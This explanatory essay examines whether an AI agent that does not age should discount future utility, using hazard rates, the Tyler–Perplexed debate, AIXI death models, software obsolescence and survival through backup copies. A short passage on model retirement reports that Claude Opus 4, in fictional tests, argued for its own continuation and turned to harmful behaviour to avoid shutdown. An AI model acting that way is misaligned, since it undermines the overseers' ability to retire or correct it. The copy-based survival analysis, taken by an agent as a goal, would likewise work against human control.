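# Should an Agent That Does Not Age Discount the Future?

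## What discounting is, and the argument about machines that do not age

Discounting means giving a good less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years, and people do it informally when they prefer a sum of money now to the same sum next year. *Temporal discounting*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the EA Forum, gives the example of someone who cares less about their income in 40 years because they may well be dead by then. That reason depends on the fact that humans age and die. An artificial agent need not age, and its builders may be able to make its accidental destruction rare. How much reason would such an agent still have to discount, and how should the remaining dangers, such as an asteroid impact, affect the weight it gives to different future times?

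The answer matters because small annual losses compound. If each year of delay removes 5% of a good's remaining weight, a good a century away counts for just under 1/168 of what it would count for today. The table gives the weight left after ten, a hundred and a thousand years for four annual rates of loss.

| Weight lost per year | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
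| 5% | 0.60 | 0.0059 | about 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

An agent in the top row has no practical interest in the next millennium, while an agent in the bottom row cares about it almost as much as about this afternoon. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that comparisons between actions with permanent effects, such as those that risk human extinction, are usually extremely sensitive to the discount rate.

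### Money, utility and four definitions

Most everyday discounting concerns money. Interest and economic growth both affect how much a dollar can do at a given date, but neither is a reason to care less about later wellbeing. A person who can earn 5% interest should prefer $100 today to $100 next year even if they care about both years equally, because today's $100 will have grown to $105 by then. If economic growth makes people richer in fifty years, an extra dollar will do less for them then than it does now.

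Utility here means a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. It cannot be invested to earn interest. Interest and growth affect which outcome comes about and how much good money does in it, and the outcome's utility already accounts for both effects. From here on, the only question is whether an agent should count a unit of utility for less because it comes later.

An agent that discounts utility adds up the future like this:

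V = D(0)u(0) + D(1)u(1) + D(2)u(2) + …

Here u(t) is the utility that arrives in year t, and D(t), the *discount function*, is the weight given to a unit of that utility in a decision made now. The present has weight 1. If someone values the pleasure of a week at the sea two years from now at nine-tenths of the same pleasure today, then D(2) = 0.9.

The *discount rate* is the proportional speed at which the discount function falls at a given time, or −D′(t)/D(t). If the rate is constant, the discount function is an exponential curve, like the 5% row of the table, which has a continuous rate of about 5.13% a year. The rate can also vary with t. Someone who badly wants a treat today instead of tomorrow, but does not care whether it comes on day 30 or day 31, has a high rate at the start and a rate close to zero a month out. When day 30 arrives, they will be impatient again and want to abandon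 the patient plan they made a month earlier. Their preferences lack *time consistency*, the property that a plan judged best today is still judged best later if nothing new is learned.

Those two terms describe the shape of the weights, and two more describe the reasons for them. *Pure time preference*, which some writers call terminal discounting, means giving later utility less weight just because it comes later. Someone has a pure time preference if they would accept 70 minutes of dentistry next year to avoid 60 minutes today, while certain that either appointment would take place and that nothing else would differ. *Instrumental discounting* means acting as if the future counted less because of facts such as risk or ignorance, while valuing all times equally. Someone who eats strawberries tonight because the fruit may spoil by Thursday is discounting instrumentally, since they value Thursday's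 pleasure just as much but may not get it.

These two kinds of discounting can be impossible to tell apart from the outside. A person whose disease gives them a 5% chance of death each year will make many of the same choices as a person who simply cares 5% less about each further year. The difference that matters for an agent that does not age appears when the risk changes. If the first person's disease is cured, their interest in the distant future should grow, while a cure would not change how much the second person discounts.

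### How the question arose

In January 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, published a short essay called "Against Discount Rates". He rejected a discount rate in what he called pure preferences, arguing mainly that it discriminates between people according to when they live. His opening sentence did allow a rate that stands in for inflation, the return on other investments, or the chance of a catastrophe that destroys goods or the people who would have enjoyed them. He also criticized would-be designers of artificial intelligence who could not make their mathematics work over an infinite future and proposed to stop the machine's planning at a thousand years. He pointed out that such a machine would have no reason to avoid an action that blew up the galaxy in year 1,001.

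The question about machines that do not age came up in comment threads of about 2010–2011 on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, argued that most discounting happens without a discount function built into an agent's goals, because other facts already make the agent act as if the future mattered less. The agent may die before a good arrives. It also ages, so it would get less from the good later on (Tyler would rather have had his grandmother's inheritance while he was young and fit). It predicts the future poorly and has little reliable influence over distant events. This is why a person sensibly spends more thought on tomorrow than on a day a year off, which they can think about when it is closer.

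Every item on the list depends on what the agent can do and what can happen to it. Tyler argued that for a machine that does not age and has a low chance of dying, those two causes of discounting disappear, and better foresight and wider influence shrink the others. He thought little discounting would remain. The machine could still be hit by a large celestial body "for a while", and since its chances of dying would vary over time, its discounting should vary with them. He wanted the machine to work this out as it went along, rather than have designers build it in.

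His main opponent, who posted as Perplexed, accepted much of this despite the heated exchange. Perplexed agreed that a risk of death affects choices the way a discount rate does, and that such discounting is instrumental. He also gave a reason not to treat it as a basic preference, which is that a fixed discount function will misjudge options that change the agent's chance of dying. But he did not accept that all discounting is instrumental. He held that he cared less, now, about a life 101 years away than about a life next year, that most people would say the same, and that nobody had shown this to be an error.

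Perplexed compared two principles. Under the weaker one, the value I place today on a life one year from now equals the value I will place, a hundred years from now, on a life one year after that. Under the stronger one, the value I place today on a life one year from now equals the value I place *today* on a life 101 years from now. Only the stronger principle rules out discounting, and in Perplexed's view Yudkowsky had simply assumed it. Combined with time consistency, the weaker principle forces the discount function to be exponential but leaves the rate open, so zero is one of many permissible rates. This seems right as logic. It shows that consistency alone cannot settle whether to discount, but it gives no reason for a rate above zero, and Perplexed admitted that he had not yet offered one on moral grounds.

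He did have a mathematical reason, which he explained with a story. A man intends to play the board game go forever. He gains 1 unit of utility for each win and loses 1 for each loss. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70% of the time, for an average of 0.4 units an hour. If he plays fast, a game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6 units an hour. Fast play earns more per hour, although the total is infinite either way. The local professional offers him lessons. Each week of lessons takes away 50 units, keeps him from playing that week, and turns 1% of his losses into wins.

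Suppose that this go player plays fast and never sleeps. He loses about 151 units by taking the first week of lessons, counting the play he misses, and afterwards gains an extra 0.024 units an hour, so he recovers the loss in a little under nine months. Recovering the loss from the second week takes slightly longer, because he has fewer lost games left to turn into wins. With endless time ahead, every week of lessons eventually gains him more than he loses by taking it, so without discounting he keeps taking lessons and never plays go again. With a positive discount rate, he eventually stops taking lessons, because the discounted gain from one more week falls below the loss.

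Tyler was not troubled by this. He replied that people can barely see ten years ahead, so instrumental discounting already protects them from infinite sums. That is a reasonable point about people, but it fits poorly with his own claim about machines. An agent that sees far ahead, does not age and hardly ever dies lacks most of the protection he relied on, so the go player's predicament is more pressing for it than for us.

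The two also disagreed about evidence. Tyler proposed testing whether an agent's discounting changes when its risk of death changes, and concluding that the discounting was instrumental if it does. Perplexed answered that such a change shows only that the agent responds rationally to risk, not that risk explains all of its discounting. Suppose an agent discounts at about 7% a year when its risk of death is 5%, and at about 3% once the risk has fallen to 1%. The rate has fallen with the risk, but about two percentage points of it were never due to risk. Tyler then proposed a better test, which was to work out the curve that death, ageing and uncertainty would produce in an agent that valued all times equally, and treat any departure from that curve as a sign of pure time preference. This test requires knowing the curve, and neither man calculated one. The exchange then deteriorated, and Perplexed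 eventually asked Tyler to go away.

### The parts of Tyler's claim

Tyler's few lines about the machine and the celestial body contain several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

Tyler claims that certain sources of discounting can be removed. His phrases "doesn't age" and "low chance of dying" describe separate properties. The *hazard rate*, h(t), is the chance per unit of time of being destroyed, given survival so far. Ageing makes this rate rise. An agent that does not age avoids the rise, but its hazard rate might be constant and high. For example, a machine with a 5% chance of destruction every year, however old it is, does not age, but it lasts only about 20 years on average. Agelessness alone therefore removes less of the reason to discount than it may seem to, and Tyler's argument depends mostly on the low chance of destruction, which is a matter of engineering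 and circumstance. Foresight and influence are separate from both ageing and the risk of destruction. Both men came to agree that more computing power improves some predictions but not others.

He also claims that the remaining risk is small, but he gave no numbers. The table above shows how much they matter. If the remaining dangers amount to one chance in a thousand each year, the agent gives an outcome a thousand years away about a third of full weight. If they amount to one in a million, it has almost no reason to discount over any period that human planners consider. Collisions with celestial bodies are only one possible danger, and others may be larger.

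Tyler said that the danger would last "for a while" but did not say why it should end. Perhaps he expected the machine to learn to deflect asteroids, or to spread beyond the reach of any single impact. Whatever the reason, a danger that fades implies a discount rate that falls over time. Yudkowsky warned in his essay that any discount curve other than the exponential sets an agent against its future selves, as happens to a person who is always impatient about today. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which appeared at about the time of the exchange, provided tools for working out whether this objection also applies to a rate that falls because the world is getting safer. It extended the usual model to let an agent's discount function change with its age, and showed which such functions lead the agent to abandon its earlier plans.

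The last question is who should set the rate. Tyler wanted to leave it to the machine. He argued that a capable agent will try to preserve its basic goals as it improves itself, so if its designers write short-sightedness into those goals, the agent will keep it long after the limitations that once excused it have gone. He compared discounting to valuing energy or gold. An agent that needs them will come to value them without being told to, and will usually judge their worth better than its designers could. Perplexed did not want a fixed rate wired in either. He imagined a machine that would learn its values by studying human beings, find that they discount, and adjust as their lifespans and attitudes changed. But he saw that giving a machine goals in which every time counts equally also means choosing a discount function, which Tyler's wording tends to hide. That function is flat, with D(t)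 = 1 throughout, so the designer has wired in a rate of zero.

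## How a chance of dying becomes a discount rate

How much a risk of death should make an agent discount depends on its chances of survival. The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that an agent alive now will still exist at time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard rate is the proportional speed of that fall:

h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t) = −d ln S(t)/dt

The hazard rate is the proportion of survivors that fail in a given period. Suppose 1,000 machines start work together, 500 are still running ten years later, and five of those fail in the following month. The hazard rate is then 1% a month, although only 0.5% of the original machines failed that month.

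Now let the agent receive utility u(t) while it exists and nothing afterwards. It does not know how long it will last, so it averages over all possible lifespans. A unit of utility due in year 30 forms part of the total for every lifespan longer than 30 years, and of no other. Those lifespans have a combined probability of S(30). The agent's expected total is therefore

V = S(0)u(0) + S(1)u(1) + S(2)u(2) + …

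An agent that discounts uses the same formula with D(t) in place of S(t). If D(t) = S(t), the discount rate, −D′(t)/D(t), equals the hazard rate, −S′(t)/S(t), at every time.

The idea that an uncertain lifespan makes people impatient goes back at least to John Rae in 1834 (Leung, 2000, *Why Do Some Households Save So Little?*). Economists usually take the formula from *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965). *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier, 2007) sets out a version that allows for pure time preference, in which the agent's discount rate is the hazard rate plus the rate of pure time preference. Tyler's test for pure time preference needed a curve that he never calculated, and S(t) is the part of that curve due to death.

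### A constant hazard

If the hazard rate is a constant h, then S(t) = exp(−ht), and the agent discounts exponentially. A 5% chance of death each year corresponds to h = −ln 0.95, or about 0.0513 a year. Only a constant rate makes survival memoryless, as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes, meaning that the agent's prospects do not depend on how long it has already lasted. This is the case for an agent that does not age in a world whose dangers do not change. However, the agent must also know the rate to discount exponentially. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) derives exponential discounting for a known, constant hazard, and an unknown one leads to a different curve.

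The value of a steady flow of utility u is now easy to find. Adding up u·exp(−ht) over all future time gives

V = u/h

This is the yearly flow multiplied by the agent's average remaining lifespan, 1/h. That lifespan is about 19.5 years at a 5% yearly risk of death and a million years at a risk of one in a million.

The same equivalence holds in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards. Designers usually multiply a reward by a factor γ, a little below 1, for each step of delay. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) proves that every way of behaving has the same value with this discounting as it would for an agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. A designer who sets γ at 0.99 gets a machine that plans as if it had, on average, about 100 steps to live, even if it is in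 no danger.

Other hazards can also justify discounting. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may come and eat them first. The bird should discount the berries at the hazard rate of the crows' arrival, and it would have this reason to do so even if it could not die. A risk of death acts like a general discount rate because death would deprive the bird of everything it might otherwise enjoy, whereas the crows threaten only the berries.

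Someone can discount future utility without preferring to spend money early. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* (Barro and Friedman, 1977) considers a person who weights each year's utility by the chance of living to enjoy it, and who can buy annuities and life insurance at fair prices. If the market interest rate is zero and the person has a 5% chance of dying this year, a fair annuity turns $100 today into about $105 next year for those who survive, because those who die forfeit their share. Next year's utility counts for 5% less, but buying next year's consumption also costs 5% less. The two effects cancel, so the person does best to spend the same amount every year, and no one could detect the discounting from their spending alone.

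### The go player with a limited life

Perplexed gave his go player a 5% yearly chance of death as one way to avoid endless lessons, but did not work out how many lessons the player should then take. To work this out, we can assume that the player spends 40 hours a week on go, 52 weeks a year, and faces the same risk of death whether he plays or studies. He takes his lessons without a break and pays the 50 units at the start of each week. Each week of lessons turns 1% of his remaining losses into wins, and he never forgets what he learns.

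The risk of death does not affect the choice between fast and slow play. Fast play earns 0.6 units an hour, or 1,248 a year, and slow play earns 0.4 an hour, or 832 a year. Dividing these yearly earnings by 0.0513 gives lifetime totals of about 24,300 units for fast play and 16,200 for slow play. The risk shrinks both totals by the same factor, so fast play stays ahead. It also stays ahead as he improves, because a slow player can never earn more than one unit an hour.

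Lessons are different, because he pays now and gains later. The first week costs him 74 units: the 50-unit fee and the 24 units he would have earned by playing. It raises his earnings by 0.96 units a week for the rest of his life, which is worth about 973 units. He should clearly take it. After n weeks of lessons he earns

120 − 96 × 0.99ⁿ

units in each week of play. Every further lesson has fewer losses left to work on, and it also costs more, because a stronger player gives up a more valuable week. The 183rd lesson still pays, with a gain of about 156 units for a cost of about 155. The 184th falls short by a fraction of a unit.

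So he should study for three and a half years, after which he will win about 94% of his games. He has roughly a one in six chance of dying before he plays any of them, but the plan is still worth about 80,000 units, over three times as much as taking no lessons. A player who was certain to live forever but discounted utility by 5% a year would make the same choice.

The same calculation for smaller risks gives the following.

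| Yearly chance of death | Weeks of lessons that pay | Years of study | Games he then wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 183 | 3.5 | 94% |
| 1% | 338 | 6.5 | 98.7% |
| 0.1% | 566 | 10.9 | 99.9% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1,253 | 24 | all but about 1 in 740,000 |

At these low risks, cutting the player's risk of dying tenfold adds only about 230 lessons, or four and a half years. A player with a one-in-a-million risk has an expected lifespan of a million years but studies for only 24 of them before going back to the coffee shop. Only a player who never dies keeps studying forever. Here even a very small discount rate prevents the paradox.

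### Aversion to risk over a lifetime

The equivalence assumes that the agent cares only about the average of its possible lifetime totals. Such an agent is indifferent between a life worth 1,000 units for certain and an even chance of a life worth 2,000 or nothing. Many people would take the certain life. They could do so while valuing every year equally, because they are being cautious about the lifetime total, not its timing.

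Bommier shows that an agent with this kind of caution discounts the future at a higher rate than its hazard rate. It can't rule out dying early, but it can move good things forward so that it will have had them even if it does.

The extra discounting can be large, and it need not disappear when the danger does. Suppose an agent rates a lifetime total of U units at 1 − exp(−kU), where a larger k means more caution. If it receives a steady flow u and faces a constant hazard h, Bommier's formula gives a discount rate of h + ku. Let ku be 2% a year. With a 5% yearly chance of death the agent discounts at about 7%, and with a one-in-a-million chance it still discounts at about 2%. Good things in the far future come only to agents that have lived a long time, and this agent already rates a long life as close to the best possible. (Milder caution behaves better. If the agent rates its life by the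 square root of the total, the extra discounting does fade as the hazard falls.)

This complicates the argument between Tyler and Perplexed. If an agent's discount rate stays two percentage points above its risk of death as the risk falls, the excess might come from caution about its lifetime total rather than pure time preference. Bommier proves that under any one pattern of mortality, such cautious agents can imitate agents with pure time preference as closely as one likes. In the example, even changing the hazard would not distinguish the two. That would require changing how good the agent's life is, because ku grows with u and pure time preference does not. So designers who want a machine's discounting to fall along with its risk of death have to leave pure time preference out of its goals and also watch how it treats risk to its lifetime total.

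### Death as missing probability

The equivalence also holds only if the hazard stays the same whatever the agent does. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which it does not. At every step, an agent can choose a safe reward of 1 or a risky reward of 2, and the risky choice has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The agent also discounts, giving the first reward a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Always choosing the safe reward is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one would be worth 2 if it were harmless, but the danger reduces this to 2/3. No single discount curve can represent the danger here, because only the risky choice carries it.

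Once an agent can affect its own survival, the value it assigns to being dead also matters a great deal. So far that value has been zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that an agent can value death at zero without anyone having chosen that value. The paper studies AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could fully run. AIXI weighs hypotheses about its environment, and some of them give the possible next observations probabilities that add up to less than 1. For example, a hypothesis might give a 60% chance to one observation and a 35% chance to the only other one. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 5% as the chance that no observation comes. AIXI acts only in response to observations, so it would never act again, and they call this death.

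A more familiar way to model death is to assign the missing 5% to a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. Their Theorem 5 states that every plan has the same value in both models, because leaving the rewards after death out of the sum gives the same total as including them as zeros. An agent with missing probabilities therefore treats death as worth exactly zero, although nobody wrote that number into its goals.

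Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but it can if the agent can die. Suppose a Go player who plays for as long as he lives earns 0.6 an hour from fast play and 0.4 from slow play. If we subtract 1 from each, fast play earns −0.4 and slow play −0.6, so fast play is still better by 0.2. But death still earns 0, which is now better than both.

Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative and at least one of its options has some value, it will avoid any action that is certain to kill it at once (Theorem 7). If its rewards are all negative, it will take such an action whenever it can (Theorem 8). Death is therefore the worst outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Designers can prevent this reversal by giving death an explicit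 reward and shifting it along with the others. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards on purpose, so that a machine would destroy itself before it became dangerously capable, though they admit that a suicidal machine would carry its own risks.

None of this happens to an agent that cannot affect its hazard. Subtracting a constant from the value of every hour of its life lowers the value of all its plans equally, so it still chooses as a discounting agent would.

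Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability means death. A hypothesis may have just stopped making predictions, in which case the gap reflects ignorance. They know of no strong argument that such gaps tend to match real chances of dying. A cautious agent can handle ignorance by assuming the worst rewards that could follow. If the worst possible reward is 0, this gives the same value as treating the gap as death. In their example, however, the worst reward is 1, so an agent that treats the gap as ignorance values the risky option at 4/3 and chooses it over the safe option, worth 1. An agent that treats the gap as death values the risky option at 2/3 and chooses the safe one. So a real agent would need some evidence about which kind of gap it faced before its missing probability could count as a hazard rate.

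### Goals that outlast the agent

Giving zero value to everything after death is right for the go player, whose utility comes only from games he plays himself, but wrong for many people. Leung's model applies this assumption to savers who have no wish to leave anything behind and cannot buy annuities. If they have some income for life, they do best to use up their savings before the oldest age they could reach, in some simulations only a few years after retirement. Parents who care about their children have a reason to keep some money, because it will still do good after they die.

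Some agents have goals that concern the world and not their own experiences. Let w(t) be the utility that such an agent expects at time t if it is still active, and v(t) the utility it expects if it has died by then. Its overall expectation for that time is

S(t)w(t) + (1 − S(t))v(t) = v(t) + S(t)[w(t) − v(t)]

The agent discounts only the second part, the difference its continued presence makes, for the chance that it dies. It gives full weight to v(t), the good that would exist without it. When v(t) is zero, the formula is the same as the go player's.

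A machine whose goal is a healthy forest has a 5% chance of being destroyed each year. It can plant an oak today that needs no further care and will be at its best in 80 years. The machine has less than a 2% chance of lasting that long, but it should not value the oak less for that reason, because the oak will grow either way. If the machine instead plans to prune the tree in 80 years, it should count the benefit of pruning at less than 2% of its full value, because it will probably not be there to do it. Its risk of destruction is a reason to act soon and to train a successor, but not to prefer trees that grow fast.

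Such an agent still has to discount for dangers to the things it values. Suppose the go player comes to care about how well his local club plays, and a week of teaching would improve the club's results by 0.96 units a week. If the improvement ended when he died, it would be worth about 973 units, like his own first lesson. If it instead lasted as long as the club, and the club had a 1% chance of closing each year whether or not he was alive, it would be worth about 5,000 units. The right hazard rate in that second case is the club's, and making the player immortal would not change it. The risk of a flood that would both drown the player and destroy the club counts toward both hazard rates.

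Wyeth and Hutter's mathematics allows goals of this kind because designers can assign a utility to a history that ends, so the end of the agent's observations does not have to count as zero. But that utility can depend only on what the agent has observed by then, so the good its work does afterwards can be included only as an estimate.

Tyler did not say which kind of goal his machine has. If it values only its own experiences, protecting it from death removes a large part of its reason to discount. If it values what it builds, the risk of its own death was a smaller part of that reason, and most of the rest depends on how long its works will last.

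## How far ageing and accidental destruction can be removed

An agent that values only its own experiences has reason to discount the future only to the extent that it might not survive to experience it. In people, most of this hazard comes from ageing. A machine might not age, and it might survive accidents that would kill a person, because someone can restore it from a copy.

### What ageing adds

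From middle age onwards, a person's hazard rate grows roughly exponentially. This is the Gompertz law, after the nineteenth-century actuary Benjamin Gompertz:

h(x) = A·exp(Gx)

Here x is age, A sets the general level of danger, and G is the speed of ageing. The hazard rate doubles every 0.693/G years. Biologists use this doubling time to measure how fast animals age, according to *Estimating the Rate of Ageing*, a guide from HAGR, a collection of databases on ageing. The demographers Cohen, Bohk-Ewald and Rau find that the Gompertz law and similar classical models describe mortality in developed countries well.

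*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) follows an imaginary group of 100,000 people who live their whole lives under the death rates of 2024. Between the ages of 60 and 65, the group shrinks from 88,595 to 84,133, which is a hazard rate of about 1% a year. Between 80 and 85, it shrinks from 58,997 to 43,776, or about 6% a year. The rate grows almost sixfold in 20 years, so it doubles about every 7.9 years.

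The next table gives the weight that a 30-year-old should put on a unit of utility at later dates if death is the only reason to discount. The second column uses real death rates. The third and fourth are for a hypothetical person whose yearly risk of death stays forever at the level of a 30-year-old (0.127%) or a ten-year-old (0.0098%).

| Years ahead | With ageing | Risk fixed at age 30 | Risk fixed at age 10 |
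|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.994 |
| 70 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.993 |

Ageing hardly matters for the first 20 years and then dominates, so the resulting curve is far from exponential. The risk of death gives a 30-year-old almost no reason to prefer this year to next year, but a strong reason to prefer their seventies to their nineties.

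The yearly risk of death is lowest at age ten. Someone who kept that risk for life would live another 10,200 years on average, compared with 69.5 for an actual ten-year-old. This overestimates life expectancy without ageing, because ten-year-olds are supervised and do not drive. By age 20 the yearly risk is 0.0714%, about seven times as high, and ageing can explain very little of that rise. An ageless adult with a 20-year-old's risk of death would live about 1,400 years on average.

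Tyler's two conditions correspond to the two constants in the Gompertz law. "Doesn't age" means G is zero, and "low chance of dying" means A is small. Either constant can change without the other. In HAGR's example of an animal experiment, the treated animals aged more slowly than the controls, with their mortality rate doubling every five months instead of every three, although their A was slightly higher.

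Ageing may also reduce how much a person gets out of the same good, which is the effect behind Tyler's remark about his grandmother's inheritance. Suppose someone's capacity to enjoy travel falls by 2% a year and they have a 1% yearly chance of dying. They should then value a trip about 3% less for each year of delay. Only the 1% is a discount on utility. The 2%, like economic growth, changes how much utility the trip would produce. An agent whose abilities never decline doesn't have this reason to want goods early, and if its abilities improve, it has a reason to wait.

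### Why people discount more than their risk of death

Evolutionary biology suggests that ageing is itself a result of discounting. An animal that a predator may kill at any time benefits from the energy it spends on repairing its body only if it survives, but benefits immediately from the energy it spends on breeding. Natural selection therefore tends to favour early breeding, even if this lowers fertility and raises mortality later on. The resulting deterioration gives the animal a further reason to mate today instead of next season, when it may be dead or less fertile.

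This fits some differences between species. Predators kill a smaller share of birds than of ground-dwelling mammals of similar size. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) point out in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* that birds also seem to invest more in maintaining their bodies, and may live even longer than lower predation alone would explain.

Robson and colleagues use a simple model to show what discount rate natural selection should produce. A female breeds at age one, survives to age two with probability p, breeds again and dies. She has a stock of food, I, and eats x of it in her first breeding season and the rest in her second. Eating an amount x lets her produce f(x) young. Her daughters inherit her way of dividing the food. If y(t) is the number of one-year-olds in year t, then

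y(t+1) = f(x)·y(t) + p·f(I − x)·y(t−1)

In the long run this population multiplies by some constant factor λ every year. Replacing y(t+1)/y(t) and y(t)/y(t−1) with λ gives

λ = f(x) + (p/λ)·f(I − x)

Animals that divide the food in the way that makes λ largest will eventually outnumber all others. That division also maximizes the right-hand side when λ is held at its highest possible value, so selection favours animals that behave as if they weighted next year's young by p/λ. The corresponding discount rate is −ln p + ln λ, the mortality rate plus the rate of population growth. With 96% survival and 1% growth, it is about 5.1% a year.

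Growth matters because a daughter born this year can have daughters of her own by next year, so early reproduction compounds like interest.

The human population grew so slowly over most of its history that growth can explain almost none of our impatience, which leaves mortality as the remaining explanation. Robson and colleagues cite death rates among hunter-gatherers of about 1% a year at age ten and 4% at age 60, which seem lower than the discount rates people show in experiments. Rogers had earlier proposed that sexual reproduction explains the difference. A mother shares only half her genes with a child who will reach her present age in 25 years, so she should value resources 25 years from now at half their present worth to her. Rogers put the resulting rate at around 2% a year. But Robson and colleagues found that sexual reproduction might well make people more patient when parents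 can choose between their own survival and that of their newborns.

Their own explanation is that food matters more when there is less of it. A hunter-gatherer's output rises until about age 45 and then declines. A 25-year-old will probably have more to give their children later, so an extra meal helps most now. A 60-year-old will probably have less to give later, so an extra meal helps most then. Young adults should therefore look more impatient than their risk of death would justify, and older adults more patient. Like Tyler's inheritance, this is a reason to discount food, not utility.

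Studies of modern adults do not find that discounting rises with the risk of death. A meta-analysis, *Aging and Economic Preferences*, combined 125 estimates and found a correlation of −0.04 between age and time preference, too small to matter by the paper's own test. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026), in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, asked 596 people aged 20 to 80 to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different delays. Among those aged 35 and over, older people discounted less. Neither result measures discounting of utility directly, since people have many reasons to prefer money earlier or later. Some older people may also be thinking of their heirs. Still, the risk of death rises sixfold between the early sixties and the early eighties, so if people continually adjusted their discounting to it, the effect should be visible.

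This is a problem for a machine that learns its values by studying people, as Perplexed imagined. It could pick up an impatience that evolution fitted to the lives of hunter-gatherers, and it could not tell from people's choices alone how much of that impatience depended on being mortal.

### Whether software ages

A program does not wear out. The same instructions will give the same results in fifty years if a working machine runs them. But the program depends on things that do wear out, and it ages unless someone replaces them.

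Disks, fans and power supplies fail more often as they get older, so an agent tied to one irreplaceable computer would age much as a person does. If a technician replaces each part before it gets very old, the hazard rate of the whole system stays roughly level. Stored data also need maintenance, because small errors appear over the years. An operator who keeps three copies can compare them regularly and correct any copy that disagrees with the other two. If nobody does this, the errors accumulate and the chance of a fatal one rises with time, which is a form of ageing. Maintenance can keep the hazard roughly constant, but only while someone has the money and the will to continue it.

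A program can also become obsolete without any part of it decaying. Fewer machines can run it as chips and operating systems change, and newer programs make it less worth running. Its hazard rate then rises with age because of these outside changes. This is a much more pressing problem for today's AI models than worn-out disks.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, usually deprecates a model before retiring it. According to its *Model deprecations*, a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date, while requests to a "retired" model fail. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, on January 5, 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Make, a firm whose customers connect Claude to other software, gave June 15, 2026 as the withdrawal date for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4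 in its notice *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

A known retirement date affects discounting differently from a risk of sudden death. Suppose an agent cares only about its own activity and knows that it will run for exactly 22 months. It should value month 21 as much as today and month 23 not at all. If it faced a constant risk of sudden death that gave it an average lifespan of 22 months, it should give month 23 about 35% of full weight. The known date creates a planning horizon much like the thousand-year cut-off that Yudkowsky criticized, except that this one reflects a fact about the agent's future.

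A model can be retired without being destroyed. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It has also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after its retirement, but does not promise to do this for every later model. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi points out that preserving the weights still depends on the company's survival, and suggests arranging for others to take over if it disappears.

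Storage preserves an agent's chance of acting later, but a go-playing agent can't win games while it is stored. For an agent that can be dormant, the discount function should be the probability that it is *active* at time t. This probability can rise as well as fall, whereas a survival function can never rise, because death is permanent. Suppose a model will certainly run for two years and then go into storage, with a 30% chance that someone restarts it in year ten and keeps it running. Its discount function is 1 for the first two years, 0 for the next eight, and 0.3 after that, so it should give more weight to utility in year 12 than in year 5.

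Retirement also differs from wear because someone decides on it, and an agent may try to influence that decision. Anthropic gives this as one reason for its policy. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and turned to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other way to avoid shutdown. Anthropic considers it more speculative that retirement might matter to the models themselves.

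Designers could even give a machine a lifespan on purpose, by programming its core code to shut it down permanently after a certain number of years or tasks. They might do this to avoid an endless duty to power and repair a machine that mattered morally, or to ensure that a tyrannical machine could not rule for ever. So when Tyler says that a machine "doesn't age", he is assuming something about its designers and operators as well as its construction.

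### Surviving accidents through copies

If a fire destroys a machine along with its building, maintenance is no help, but a copy stored elsewhere is. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculate how many copies an agent needs in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*.

Suppose accidents destroy each of N copies with probability μ in each period, independently of the others. At the end of the period, the surviving copies replace the destroyed ones. The agent disappears only if accidents destroy all N copies in the same period, which has probability μ^N. If μ is 1% a year, the agent's chance of disappearing in a given year is one in 10,000 with two copies, one in a million with three, and one in a hundred million with four. Going from one copy to three therefore reduces the agent's discount rate from about 1% a year to about 0.0001%.

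The speed of replacement matters almost as much as the number of copies. If the survivors replace missing copies every month instead of every year, each copy has about a one in 1,200 chance of being lost between repairs. The chance of losing all three in a given month is one in 1.7 billion, or about seven in a billion over a whole year, which is about 144 times lower than with yearly replacement. In general, repairing k times as often divides the yearly risk by about k^(N−1), as long as μ is small.

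An agent with a fixed number of copies has no chance of surviving for ever. The hazard stays at μ^N in each period, so the probability of surviving T periods is (1 − μ^N)^T, which falls towards zero as T grows. The number of copies must therefore grow over time, and Sandberg and Armstrong prove that very slow growth is enough.

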